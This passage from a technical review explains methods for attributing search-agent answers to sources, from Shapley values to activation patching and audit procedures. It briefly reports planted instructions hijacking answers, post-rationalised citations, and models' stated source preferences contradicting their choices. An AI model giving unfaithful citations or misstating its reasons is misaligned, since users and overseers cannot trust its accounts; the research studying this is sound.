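Each x is 1 if the subset includes that document and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight w is the document's attribution score. The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ × (|w₁| + … + |wₘ|), which pushes most weights to exactly zero. This suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few passages. In one example, 32 model calls were enough for a text of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would need 99 calls.

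In the creatine example, the log-odds are always 2.2 when A is present. When A is absent, they are 2.2 if B is present and −2.2 if it isn't, averaging 0. Fitted to all eight subsets without the penalty, the formula therefore gives A a weight of 2.2, B the same, and C zero. These weights correctly identify both useful documents but describe their joint effect badly, because a sum of separate effects can't represent a case where either document is enough. The formula predicts a probability of 96% with both documents, 75% with one and 25% with neither, while the true figures are 90%, 90% and 10%.

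This becomes a serious problem when many documents repeat a fact. If ten newspapers carry the same agency report, a random subset omits all ten only once in 1,024 draws. With 32 draws, ContextCite will probably never test the answer without the report, and will give all ten newspapers a weight of zero.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and summarising with two small open models. Deleting the sentences ContextCite scored highest lowered the probability of the answer more than deleting those chosen by attention weights or text similarity. In a second test, instructions they planted in the context took over the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in more than 95% of cases. The second test is especially convincing because the true cause was known in advance.

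### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group, handles repeated facts better. It imagines adding the documents one at a time, and gives each document its average contribution over every possible order. If U(S) is the value of a set of documents, document *i* receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [U(S with *i*) − U(S)]

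where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain *i*, and |S| is the number of documents in S.

Let U be the gain in the answer's probability over having no documents. For all three creatine documents together, U is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The documents can be added in six orders. A adds 0.8 in the three orders where it comes before B, and nothing in the other three, because B has already supplied the fact. A's Shapley value is the average, 0.4. B's is also 0.4 and C's is 0, so A and B each get half of the credit.

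| Method | A | B | C | Model calls for *m* documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (drop in log-probability) | 0 | 0 | 0 | *m* + 1 |
| ContextCite (weight on log-odds, no penalty) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 32–256 |
| Shapley value (gain in probability) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 2ᵐ |

Shapley values add up to the total gain, and documents that contribute equally get equal credit, so ten copies of an agency report would each get a tenth. Equal credit doesn't mean the model used each copy equally. It may have taken the fact from one copy and ignored the others, which would have mattered only if that copy had been missing.

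The number of model calls needed to compute exact Shapley values doubles with each extra document. Eight documents require 256 calls, and the 43 or so pages that ChatGPT's search typically returns would require almost nine trillion. Researchers therefore estimate the values from a sample of orders or subsets of the documents. Ye and Yoganarasimhan instead group similar documents, compute each group's value, and divide it equally among the group's members.

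They tested this on summaries of Amazon reviews, with eight reviews for each of 48 queries, and compared two simple rules with the exact Shapley values. Giving every review equal credit was off by more than 150% on average, and dividing the credit by retrieval relevance was off by more than 30%. Relevance scores are therefore a poor measure of reliance, partly because they give credit to every copy of the same information.

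### Faster methods and their tests

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, developed ARC-JSD, a version of leave-one-out that uses more of the model's output. Ordinary leave-one-out considers only the probabilities of the words in the answer. ARC-JSD compares the probabilities of all possible next words, with and without a given sentence in the context. If these two distributions are P and P′, and M is their average, the difference at one position in the answer is

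JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P / M) + ½ Σ P′ ln(P′ / M)

This Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, if they have no words in common. The sentence's score is the sum of the divergences at all positions in the answer. Suppose a model gives "safe" and "unsafe" a probability of 0.5 each, and deleting a sentence moves the probability of "unsafe" to "untested". If the answer contained "safe", leave-one-out would show no change, because the probability of "safe" is still 0.5, but the divergence would be 0.35.

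Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD on three sets of questions with four models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They counted how often the top-scoring sentence was one that human annotators had marked as evidence. ARC-JSD improved accuracy by about 10.7% on average over earlier methods and ran up to three times faster. For the longest texts, which averaged 94 sentences, ContextCite with 32 calls used less compute but was less accurate.

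A method scores well on this test if it finds the sentence that a person would cite, which may not be the one the model used. Like leave-one-out, ARC-JSD deletes one sentence at a time, so it can miss a fact that appears twice.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids rerunning the model. It stores every word of the documents along with an embedding of the text that precedes it. For each word in the answer, it finds the stored words with the most similar preceding text and treats them as votes for the next word. Exact Shapley values are easy to compute for this voting system, but the language model may have worked differently. A stored word can get credit only if it is identical to the word in the answer, so a document containing "harmful" gets no credit for the word "unsafe" in an answer.

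On QuoteSum, a set of 1,319 answers with marked quotations, *TokenShapley* named the right passage 91–93% of the time. A method based on the model's internal similarities scored 76–84% when Xiao and colleagues ran it, but about 90% in its developers' own tests, so *TokenShapley*'s lead may be only about two points. The comparison with ContextCite depends on the test. *TokenShapley* was slightly better at finding the labelled evidence in Wikipedia pages (an F1 score of 0.417 against 0.412). But deleting its top-scoring sentences from news articles lowered the log-probability of two models' summaries by 1.01 and 1.33, less than the 1.38 and 1.48 for ContextCite with 64 samples. The deletion test is closer to the definition of reliance, so ContextCite seems the better choice for measuring it.

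Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, designed a method for AI search engines that might one day pay publishers for their contributions. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each document supports each point. The value of a set of documents is then

U(S) = Σ wⱼ × (the highest support for point *j* from any document in S)

where wⱼ is the importance of point *j*. This formula makes exact Shapley values quick to compute. Suppose A supports a point at 0.9 and B supports it at 0.6. They share the first 0.6 equally, and A alone gets the remaining 0.3, so A receives 0.6 and B 0.3. If both supported it fully, each would receive half, as in the creatine example.

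Patel and colleagues tested the method on 295 questions with six documents each. On one of the three sets of questions, its top-ranked documents had an overlap of 0.88 with those people had marked as relevant, and it used 5.4% of the text processing that exact Shapley values required. The exact method has to generate a new answer for each subset of documents and have a model grade it. These grades are unreliable, as two answers with the same meaning received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0.

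*MaxShapley* does not test whether the answer would change without a document. If the model learned a fact in training and a retrieved page confirms it, the page still gets full credit. That may be a fair way to pay publishers, but a developer studying source preferences needs to know what influenced the model.

### When the retriever and the model disagree

The documents a retriever ranks highest may not be the ones that most affect the language model's answer. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) combines two attribution methods to measure this mismatch.

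For the retriever, they used integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes a text from meaningless placeholder words into the real words and adds up how much each word contributes to the retriever's score. Nouns and names made up about half of the most influential words for one retriever and more than 70% for the other, in line with the experiments on neural rankers. For the language model, they estimated each document's Shapley value, using the original answer throughout.

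Researchers gave three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters the retriever's top ten documents for each question. "Wasted retrieval" means that the retriever's top-ranked document was not among the three that most influenced the answer. "Noise distraction" means that the most influential document was not among the retriever's top three.

| | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted retrieval | 16.0% | 77.5% |
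| Noise distraction | 15.0% | 83.0% |

If a model ranked ten documents at random, the retriever's first choice would fall outside the model's top three 70% of the time. The highest rates, for Llama and Qwen on PopQA (a set of questions about facts from Wikipedia), are about what chance would produce. Gemma's rate of wasted retrieval was 40.5% with the same questions and retriever, so the mismatch isn't due to the retriever alone. In general, a few documents had a large influence on each answer and the rest had almost none. The ranking of the rest may be mostly noise, which would inflate these rates when no document mattered much.

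Randl and colleagues also combine the two sets of scores into one measure of alignment. They take the average retriever score of the documents that influenced the answer, subtract the average score of the others, and divide by the largest difference possible for that number of documents. Suppose four documents have retriever scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and only the second influenced the answer. The difference is 0.7 − 0.57 = 0.13. The largest possible difference is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the alignment is 0.33. It would be 1 if only the first document had influenced the answer and −1 if only the last had.

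Among answers that contained a correct label, high alignment was more than twice as common as low alignment on PopQA, and more than four times as common on a set of questions that each had several answers. This correlation may not be causal, because an easy question could produce both a good ranking and a right answer.

A developer can use mismatches between rank and influence to decide which documents to read. If the top document contains the answer but had no influence, the model may have overlooked the answer, already known it or found it elsewhere. If the top document doesn't contain the answer, the retriever needs improvement. An influential document from low in the list may be a good one that the retriever undervalued, in which case cutting the list to three results would do harm. If it is no better than the documents above it, the model may be favouring the document's publisher. The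 study used passages of only 50 to 90 words on average and didn't include agents that search repeatedly.

### When deleting a document changes the search

A document can also affect the answer by changing what the agent searches for next. In one session from *Bridge Evidence*, someone asks which political party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. The first search returns a passage that identifies the governor as Linda Lingle but doesn't mention her party. The agent then searches for her name and finds the party in another passage.

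After deleting the first passage, a developer can keep the later queries and results fixed or let the agent continue and write new queries. The probabilities below are invented.

| Version of the session | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 |
| Passage deleted, later steps fixed | 0.88 |
| Passage deleted, later steps rerun | 0.30 |

Deleting the passage lowers the chance by only 0.02 when the later steps stay fixed, because the second query and its results still contain Lingle's name. When the agent reruns the later steps, it often fails to find her name, and the chance drops by 0.60. The difference of 0.58 is the passage's effect through later searches. Fixing the steps shows whether the final answer needed the text, given everything else the agent had found, while rerunning them shows whether the agent would have reached the answer without it.

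*Bridge Evidence* reports such reruns for 1,000 questions, using a small open agent that could search up to four times. For each document the agent had read, the researchers measured how deleting it changed the answer's accuracy, the next query's results and the number of turns, and combined these effects into one score. They compared this score with how much the document helped a model that saw only that document and the question. Across 23,322 cases, the rank correlation was −0.026, so a document's usefulness on its own is a very poor predictor of its effect on the session.

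The study also found that 35.7% of documents did not help on their own, but deleting them made the answer worse. This figure is less informative than it looks because only 3.3% of documents helped on their own, so nearly every document that was harmful to delete had to fall into this group. Some of the harm may also have been accidental, since any deletion can change the steps an agent takes. On average, deleting a document slightly improved the answer.

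The evidence for how such documents work is better. Names that helped distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents.

Rerunning the agent to test each document takes many model turns. If an agent searches three times and gets ten documents each time, deleting one from the first search means generating two new queries and an answer. Testing all 30 documents once takes 10 × 3 + 10 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 60 new model turns, and running each test 20 times takes 1,200. *CausalFlow* (2026) applies the same principle to failed runs. It replaces one step, reruns everything after it, and looks for the steps whose replacement turns failure into success.

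The two versions of a session also diverge quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the action a web-browsing agent had chosen and let the agent continue. At the next step, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only 28.1% of the time. After such a change, a step-by-step comparison of the two runs is of little use, so the developer has to compare their outcomes over many repeats.

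### Attributing an agent's actions without rerunning it

Because of the resources this requires, some methods analyse the recorded session as it stands. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) attributes an agent's action first to earlier steps and then to sentences within them, but its tests covered only eight constructed sessions.

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* that an action can have several origins, depending on what one wants to explain. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, the company's policy may explain why it cancelled, while the booking number came from the customer's first message. Their method therefore starts from an auditor's question. For a search agent, the auditor might ask which document supplied the brand name in its second query.

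The method then runs a small open model on the session to compare the action the agent took with an alternative that lacks the detail in question. For each word in the session, it computes a gradient, which shows how strongly a tiny change to that word would affect the model's preference between the two actions. It gives extra weight to words related to the auditor's question and adds up the scores for each step. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the small model, compared with about 41 passes for leave-one-out and 64 for ContextCite.

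They tested the method on 1,041 of the 1,396 questions in their new benchmark, which covers simulated agents in seven areas such as customer service. Three small models, with another language model settling their disagreements, found the right origin in 64.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best large model in the comparison, found it in 60.4%. When the small models were used alone, two did much better with the new method than with leave-one-out, but the third did worse (37.8% against 45.2%).

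Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues state that their method traces the visible basis of an action and doesn't identify what caused it inside the agent's model. It also can't show what the agent would have done without a document, because it never reruns the agent. Its best use may be to pick out a few documents worth testing by rerunning the agent without them.

Scores from recorded sessions can also depend on the scorer. *Agent Step Value* (Zhang and Li, 2026) uses 1,100 recorded steps from a system that answers medical questions by searching PubMed, a database of research papers. A model estimated how likely the right answer was before and after each step. It was given either the recorded session alone or the session plus a language model's comments on it. These two versions differed on whether a step had helped or hurt in 48.3% of comparisons, while repeating the same version reversed the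 result in only 0.3%.

The comments seem to have described the right answer as supported before the agent had found any evidence for it, so the search had less room to improve the estimate. In a follow-up test, telling the comment writer to use only the recorded evidence made retrieval look helpful again on average. So even very consistent scores can be misleading, and a developer should compare only scores from the same set-up.

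### What a high score leaves unexplained

Deleting a document removes its text, publisher's name, date and place in the list at once, and moves every later document up. The score therefore can't show which of these changes affected the answer.

Suppose a hospital's page and a blog give different doses for a drug, and the model repeats the hospital's dose. If deleting the hospital's page makes that answer much less likely, the answer depended on the page. But the deletion doesn't show whether the model was influenced by the hospital's name, a clearer explanation or a more recent date. Isolating the effect of the name requires a relabelling test, which changes the name and keeps the text the same.

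A developer can score a publisher instead of a document by deleting all of a newspaper's articles together, which also prevents two articles with the same fact from hiding each other's influence. This score measures how much the answer depended on what the newspaper published. It doesn't isolate the effect of the newspaper's name, because the model might have relied on the same articles just as much under any other name.

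## Do citations and the model's own account show what it relied on?

Reading an answer's citations or asking the model where its answer came from takes far less work than deleting documents and rerunning the agent. But this evidence is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it shows what actually caused the answer.

### Citing a fact the model already knew

An agent may cite a page that says Kampala is the capital of Uganda even though it already learned this in training. Such a citation is correct but not faithful, because the agent would probably have written "Kampala" even if the page had named Entebbe, the colonial capital.

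Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, drew this distinction and called the practice post-rationalisation. Earlier research had mostly checked whether the cited document supports the claim, a test that post-rationalised citations pass. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

In a later test, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing method and found a lower rate of unfaithful citations, about one in seven, on questions based on Wikipedia. They also compared an ordinary model with three search agents trained from it by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Two of the agents post-rationalised about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often. This is unsurprising, because an agent that remembers an answer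 and cites a matching page earns the same reward as one that finds the answer on the page.

Citation counts therefore show which publishers get credit, and these may not be the publishers that shaped the answers. A model could write an answer mostly from memory, then add links that favor well-known publishers.

### What triggers a citation in a small model

van Dort and Heuss used activation patching to find out what makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct add a citation. They compared runs with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and runs with an irrelevant one. They instructed the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

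They analysed only pairs in which the model clearly favoured a citation with the relevant document and a full stop with the irrelevant one. They then copied activations between the two runs, one component at a time, and traced the decision through three stages:

1. In the earliest layer, the model processes the name "Uganda" in the document and passes information about it to the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but copying the activations at this word was enough to restore or prevent the citation. The model seems to mark the name as one it has already seen in the document.
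2. In layers 10 to 20, many attention heads and feed-forward layers each contribute a little. Corrupting one of these heads, head 8 in layer 15, removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour. Restoring a single head typically brought back only 10–30%.
3. In the later layers, other components combine these signals at the end of the answer and raise the score of the bracket that opens a citation relative to that of the full stop.

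The 60% is a share of the gap in scores between the two runs, not of the number of citations. Suppose the bracket scores 4 points higher than the full stop with the relevant document and 2 points lower with the irrelevant one. Removing 60% of this 6-point gap would reduce the bracket's lead from 4 points to 0.4, so the model would still cite the document.

Citing is easier to break than to restore, which suggests that several conditions must hold at once. The model's representation of the answer was not among the most important components, though van Dort and Heuss expected it to be central because a faithful citation should depend on how the model produced the answer. They conclude that citing may rely on a shortcut, such as matching names, that runs alongside the process that produces the answer.

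The evidence for this shortcut is incomplete. The relevant document named the subject of the question and the irrelevant one was about something else, so the effect of a matching name can't be separated from the effect of relevance. Testing a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would help to distinguish the two. Van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say whether any particular citation was unfaithful.

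If matching names do trigger citations, a page that spells a product's name exactly as the user does would have an advantage even after retrieval. The paper warns that people could exploit such triggers to attract citations their pages don't deserve.

### Turning citations up and down

Van Dort and Heuss tested whether these components control citing by multiplying the components' outputs by a constant. Multiplying by 1.2 restored more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying the outputs of the components needed for citing by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents and slightly reduced accuracy.

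Across the full set of questions, however, strengthening the components increased correct citations and, slightly, wrong ones. The components therefore seem to control how readily the model cites, rather than how well it judges whether a citation is deserved. Multiplying by 1.1 gave the best compromise.

The same adjustment helped much less on 6,808 questions that require several documents. The share of answers that cited all the necessary documents and no others rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. With a slightly larger multiplier, the number of answers with both the right content and the right citations rose from 4 to 124. Some answers failed only because the model wrote "from Document 1" instead of a number in brackets.

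These results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, and the patching used one short document at a time. They help explain when a model cites, but a search agent also must select which of many documents to cite.

### Components that use the retrieved text

Li and colleagues also applied ARC-JSD, the attribution method that compares next-word probabilities with and without a sentence, to the components inside a model. They first found the sentence that mattered most to an answer. They then converted the output of each attention head and feed-forward layer into next-word probabilities and measured how much these changed when they deleted that sentence.

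The attention heads that changed most were mainly in the higher layers, and the feed-forward layers that changed most were the middle and higher ones. In one example, Qwen2-1.5B answered that a mosquito has two wings, based on a sentence that mentions "a pair of wings". The probability of "wings" rose sharply at the feed-forward step in layer 23, and that of "two" in layers 26 and 27. Some of the words appeared first in Chinese, one of the main languages in the model's training data. The method may overstate the importance of late layers because the output of early layers often can't yet be converted sensibly into words.

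To check these components, Li and colleagues switched off the ten highest-ranked heads. This changed the answers more than switching off ten random heads, with average divergences of 2.23 and 1.53. But the spread for the random heads was 0.76, which is larger than the 0.70 difference between the averages.

The second check is more convincing. It weakened the five highest-ranked components in Qwen2-7B whenever they pushed the output away from the answer. This reduced the rate at which the model contradicted a correct answer in its context from 13.4% to 8.2% and barely changed its accuracy score. Weakening five random components reduced the rate only to 12.7% and lowered accuracy.

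Li and colleagues found components that help a model use a sentence, while van Dort and Heuss found components that help a model add a citation. If the two sets overlapped in the same model, that would be some evidence that its citations depend on its use of the documents. The two studies can't be combined to test this because they used different models and measures.

### Predicting a choice and changing it

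Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model relies on a retrieved passage or its own memory in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. For each question that a model could answer without help, they wrote two almost identical passages, one supporting the model's answer, such as "Paris", and one naming a different answer, such as "Rome". If the model answers "Rome" after being given the second passage, it has followed the passage.

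Given the conflicting passage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed it on 75 of 120 questions and answered from memory on 37. In a closely matched set of 113 questions, it followed the original passage 64% of the time and a paraphrase 65% of the time. Shuffling the passage's words reduced the rate to 32%, so the model was responding to the passage's meaning, not just to the word "Rome".

For each question, Yu and colleagues recorded the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with each of the two passages, and subtracted one state from the other. They measured the size of this difference, which shows how far the state moved, and its position along the single direction in which the differences varied most across a separate set of questions.

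They tested how well each measurement predicted whether the model would follow the passage. They then tried to change the model's choice with equal-sized pushes to its internal state. The table shows the results for Llama. For the predictions, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tested the pushes on 110 other questions, on which the model had followed its memory.

| What the method uses | Prediction score | Choices changed by the push | Accuracy kept when passage and memory agreed |
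|---|---|---|---|
| Position along the direction | 0.593 | 24 of 110 | 97.8% |
| Size of the difference | 0.960 | 0 of 110 | 70.1% |
| Scores of the two answers | 0.992 | 12 of 110 | 90.2% |

The size of the state change probably predicts well because the state of a model that ignores the passage changes little when the passage changes. But size doesn't show which way to push the state, since changes of (3, 0) and (−3, 0) both have size 3 but move it in opposite directions. When Yu and colleagues used the fitted direction to choose the sign of the size-based push, the push changed 18 choices instead of none, although accuracy was still only 78.4%.

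The fitted direction predicts poorly, perhaps because it captures only a small part of what changes on each question. It works better for control because that part is shared across questions, so pushing along it affects the choice without disturbing much else. Even so, pushing along it left 86 of the 110 choices unchanged. The prediction result was also less clear in another model, Qwen2.5-7B, where size and direction predicted about equally well on a second set of questions.

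Pushing also affected longer answers. In 197 short paragraphs by the open model OLMo-2, the share of claims that came from the passage rose from 12.5% to 51.0%. Pushing the other way lowered it to 4.2%.

A developer who finds an internal signal that predicts an agent's choices therefore can't assume that the signal causes them, or that changing it would correct a bias. The method also shows whether the model relied on the passage or its memory only when the two disagree. If both give "Paris", it can't show which one produced the answer. This matters for citations because post-rationalisation is hardest to detect when the passage and memory agree. It also doesn't test preferences between publishers, because it only compares the passage with memory.

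### Asking the model where its answer came from

Instead of looking inside the model, a user might simply ask it whether an answer came from a document or from memory. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, investigated how four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answer this question. The models read one sentence, answered a factual question, and then had to describe their source as "context" (the document) or "knowledge" (their memory). This is the expected pattern when the question is about the capital of France:

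| Document | Answer | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

Afendulev and colleagues considered three ways in which a model might produce these reports:

1. It rereads the document and checks whether the document contains the answer.
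2. It compares the answer with what it knows, and reports "context" if the two disagree.
3. It uses information left over from when it produced the answer.

To tell these apart, they edited the model's key-value cache. As a model processes text, it stores two lists of numbers for each word, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later words. A word's numbers also depend on the text before it. Because each word has its own stored numbers, researchers can change those for a document without changing those for the question and answer, or the reverse.

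They first changed the document after the model had answered but before they asked where the answer came from. For example, after a model read that the capital was Tokyo and answered "Tokyo", they replaced the document with the sentence about Canada. The model still reported "context" every time, even though it could quote the new sentence. When a model answered "Paris" from memory and they then inserted a document that supported this answer, it still reported "knowledge". So the models were not simply rereading the document when they reported a source.

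They then took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the stored record of the question and answer from one run to the other. In all four models, the report changed to match the copied record in every case. The receiving run's document and the words of its answer had stayed the same, so neither rereading the document nor judging the answer can fully explain the report. Copying a record from a run with the same kind of document changed nothing. With real Wikipedia paragraphs in place of single sentences, the report followed the copied record in at least 97.2% of cases.

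In the two smaller models, most of the relevant information lay along one direction per layer for the question and another for the answer. Suppose the stored values are (5, 2) in the run that supplies the record and (1, 3) in the run that receives it, where the first number is the position along one of these directions. Copying both numbers gives (5, 2), and the report changes. Copying both but then restoring the original first number gives (1, 2). When Afendulev and colleagues made this restoration in both keys and values, at most 1.1% of reports changed. Copying only the first number gives (5, 3), and this kind of copy changed at least 97.9% of reports.

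### What a self-report is worth

These experiments show that a model's report of its source depends on what happened while it was answering and isn't just made up afterwards, but not that the report is accurate. When the document states that the capital of France is Paris, the models report "context", although they can also answer correctly without it. The stored information might record that the model used the document, or only that a document with the answer was available. If it records only availability, the model would also report "context" for a post-rationalised citation.

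Some evidence connects the information to actual use. Afendulev and colleagues pushed the stored values along the same direction while the model was answering, and instructed it to use the opposite source. With a document that named Tokyo, pushing towards memory changed 71% of answers in one model and 51% in the other. Pushing towards the document changed 85% and 73%. These results don't settle whether the direction reflects use of a relevant document or only its presence, because detecting such a document may make a model more likely to use it. A further test that kept the document the same and varied the instructions didn't separate the two explanations either.

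The results also cover only runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected report. Most runs met this condition, but the results show only how models produce the expected reports, not how often their reports are right. The models also had to choose only between one document and their memory, which is much easier than identifying which of 40 search results shaped a sentence.

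Self-reports may be less reliable in long sessions. If an agent deletes old search results to save space and then reprocesses the shortened conversation, its stored record of the answer will no longer reflect those results. Asking about sources before the deletion would avoid this problem. Afendulev and colleagues didn't test sessions with such deletions.

### Asking which sources a model prefers

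A model's account of its general preferences can also be wrong. Khan and colleagues asked models which of two sources they preferred, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from their relabelling tests. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings minus the share ordered oppositely. If a model ranks three newspapers A, B, C when asked, but its choices rank them A, C, B, the rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33.

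Agreement varied widely between models and between kinds of source. Preferences also looked stronger when Khan and colleagues asked the models about them directly. This may be because a direct question gives the model only the names to compare, while in the relabelling test it also sees the texts.

Sometimes a model's stated preference was the reverse of its actual one. When Khan and colleagues replaced news outlets' names with their follower counts on X, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but it tended to choose stories from those with more. Models were more consistent about academic journals, favouring those with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent papers, both when asked and when choosing.

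A developer therefore can't find out which sources an agent prefers by asking it. The answers may help the developer decide which sources to test, but the test has to use choices like those the agent makes in practice.

### Reasons written before a choice

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning sometimes mentions the source. Song and colleagues give two examples from their shopping tests. In one, an agent justified its choice by "typical Walmart pricing". In the other, an agent chose a rug from Home Depot partly because that shop was "more likely to provide a clear price". The agent also described the rug as a Safavieh, a brand that doesn't appear in the listing as printed in the paper.

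Such reasoning is useful because it suggests a cause that researchers can test. Adding the same suitable price to both listings tested the assumption that the preferred shop is cheap. This removed 75% of Tulu-3-8B's preference, measured as the excess over an even split, but only 6% of Qwen3.5-27B's. The assumption about price may therefore explain most of one model's preference and very little of another's, even if both give it as their reason.

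A model can also prefer a source without writing out any reasoning. Song and colleagues trained models to favour invented shops, using examples that contained only the final choice. The preference appeared in a test that measured the probability of each choice without letting the model write anything. If such a model later explained its choices, it might give reasons that had played no part in them.

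Song and colleagues don't report how often agents' reasoning mentions the source, but their relabelling test could provide a figure, because the agent wrote its reasoning before every choice. If the agent switches items to stay with the preferred address when the addresses are swapped, the address almost certainly caused the change. GPT-5.4-nano saw 446 pairs of shopping items, each in two orders, which gives 892 comparisons between original and swapped addresses. Its choices favoured the preferred address by 19.2 percentage points, so it must have switched items to follow that address in at least 171 comparisons.

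A researcher could read the reasoning in those cases and count how often the agent gives the shop as a reason. If it did so in 50 of the 171, for example, relying on the reasoning alone would miss about 70% of the cases where the address decided the choice. The researcher should also read the reasoning in the comparisons where the choice stayed the same. If the agent mentions the shop just as often there, a mention is not evidence that the shop affected the choice.

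## How can a developer audit a search agent for source preferences that vary by topic?

An agent's citations and self-reports can suggest which publishers it favours, but only experiments can confirm the preference. An audit should find out whether the agent treats a publisher differently on two topics, at which stage the difference arises, and whether it is justified. The procedure below is for developers who run their own search tool, because they can record everything the agent sees and replay it with changes.

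### Logging each stage

Most steps of the audit replay recorded sessions, so the log has to be complete enough to rebuild a session exactly.

| Stage | What to log |
|---|---|
| Set-up | Model version, system prompt, date, version of the search index, user's language and location |
| Query rewriting | Every query word for word, and the round it belongs to |
| Retrieval | The retriever's ranked list, the list after reranking, and the scores |
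| Reading | The exact text, names and addresses that the model received, in order, and any pages it opened |
| Answer | The full answer, its citations and any written reasoning |

The developer should log the model version for every response. When Jiang and colleagues repeatedly questioned ChatGPT, two sessions switched to a fallback model without notice, one after 14 runs and the other after 16. An auditor who missed the switch would average citations from two models.

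The developer also has to decide what counts as one source. Jiang and colleagues kept subdomains separate, so health.example.com and money.example.com would be two sources. Song and colleagues merged all addresses under the same registered domain. Merging usually suits a topic audit better, because if a newspaper keeps its health and finance pages on separate subdomains, the developer has to count them as one source to compare how the agent treats the newspaper across topics. On a blogging platform, though, merging would count thousands of unrelated authors as one source.

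### Choosing topics and queries in advance

The developer should define the topics before looking at any citations. Someone who first notices a publisher with an odd citation record and then defines a topic to fit it can find a difference between topics in almost any data.

Selvam and Ghosh drew 130 questions from a set of 500, with 13 from each of ten everyday topics and 26 from each of five phrasings, such as plain questions, first-person stories and terse search terms. In a topic audit, every topic should have the same mix of phrasings. If the health questions are mostly stories and the finance questions mostly search terms, a difference due to phrasing will look like one due to topic. Selvam and Ghosh also decided which facts each answer had to contain, typically about five, before the agent searched, so the retrieved pages couldn't influence which facts counted.

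Some queries will be unusable. Of Song and colleagues' 1,500 shopping requests, 1,466 produced at least one comparison for Llama-4-Maverick but only 785 did for Gemini-3.7-Flash. To get more hotel requests, they wrote four versions of each of 143 existing ones, using a different location each time. This is easy to do, but an agent will probably treat "budget hotel in Madrid" much like "budget hotel in Toronto", so an audit that does this should count all versions of a request as one unit in its statistics.

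Before the first run, the developer should also write down which publishers and topics matter most, the smallest gap worth acting on, and the standard for a justified preference. They should set aside some queries to check any unexpected finding, since an effect found in one set of questions may not appear in another.

### Finding the stage

For each publisher and topic, the developer computes how often the search returned the publisher and, when it did, how often the agent cited it. These rates show roughly where the topics differ, and the developer can then use replay to test the cause.

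It makes sense to start with the queries, because they affect every later step. The developer replays them unaltered as a control, and again without any publisher names or site restrictions that the user didn't ask for.

Next, the developer keeps the queries fixed and compares the lists before and after reranking. Suppose a publisher supplies 10% of the retriever's candidates on both health and finance, but 20% of the reranked list on health. The reranker has increased the publisher's share on health. If the publisher already supplies more of the candidates on health than on finance, the retriever may favour its health pages or the index may contain more of them. Counting the publisher's pages on each topic in the index helps to distinguish these explanations.

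### Comparing equally good documents

The developer can measure the model's own preference by running Song and colleagues' matched comparisons separately on each topic. Each comparison scores +1 if the agent selects only the publisher's document, −1 if only the rival's, and 0 otherwise.

The judge that decides which requirements a document meets needs checking on every topic. Song and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 375 results each for shopping and accommodation, but only 100 for academic papers. If a judge makes more mistakes on finance than on health, more of the finance pairs will be unequal, and the audit may report a source preference that is really an error by the judge.

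Song and colleagues also dropped runs in which the agent selected nothing, because they contain no information about preference. An audit should report how many runs it drops on each topic, since an agent that selects nothing in half its finance runs may be choosing under different conditions there than in its health runs.

If the matched comparisons show a gap between topics, the developer can hide the publishers' names and web addresses to see how much of the gap disappears, and then run a relabelling test on each topic. The names used in the test should be plausible for both topics, so that an odd pairing of name and topic doesn't affect the agent's choice. An invented name can serve as a baseline. If a newspaper beats the invented name on health but does no better than other newspapers, the agent may just favour familiar names.

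### Looking inside the model

With access to the weights, the developer can find which components carry the effect of a publisher's name by using activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of the model into another. The two runs should differ only in the name of one document's publisher, and both names should split into the same number of tokens (the word pieces a model reads) so that later positions line up. The developer should measure how much more strongly the model favours citing that document over the competing one.

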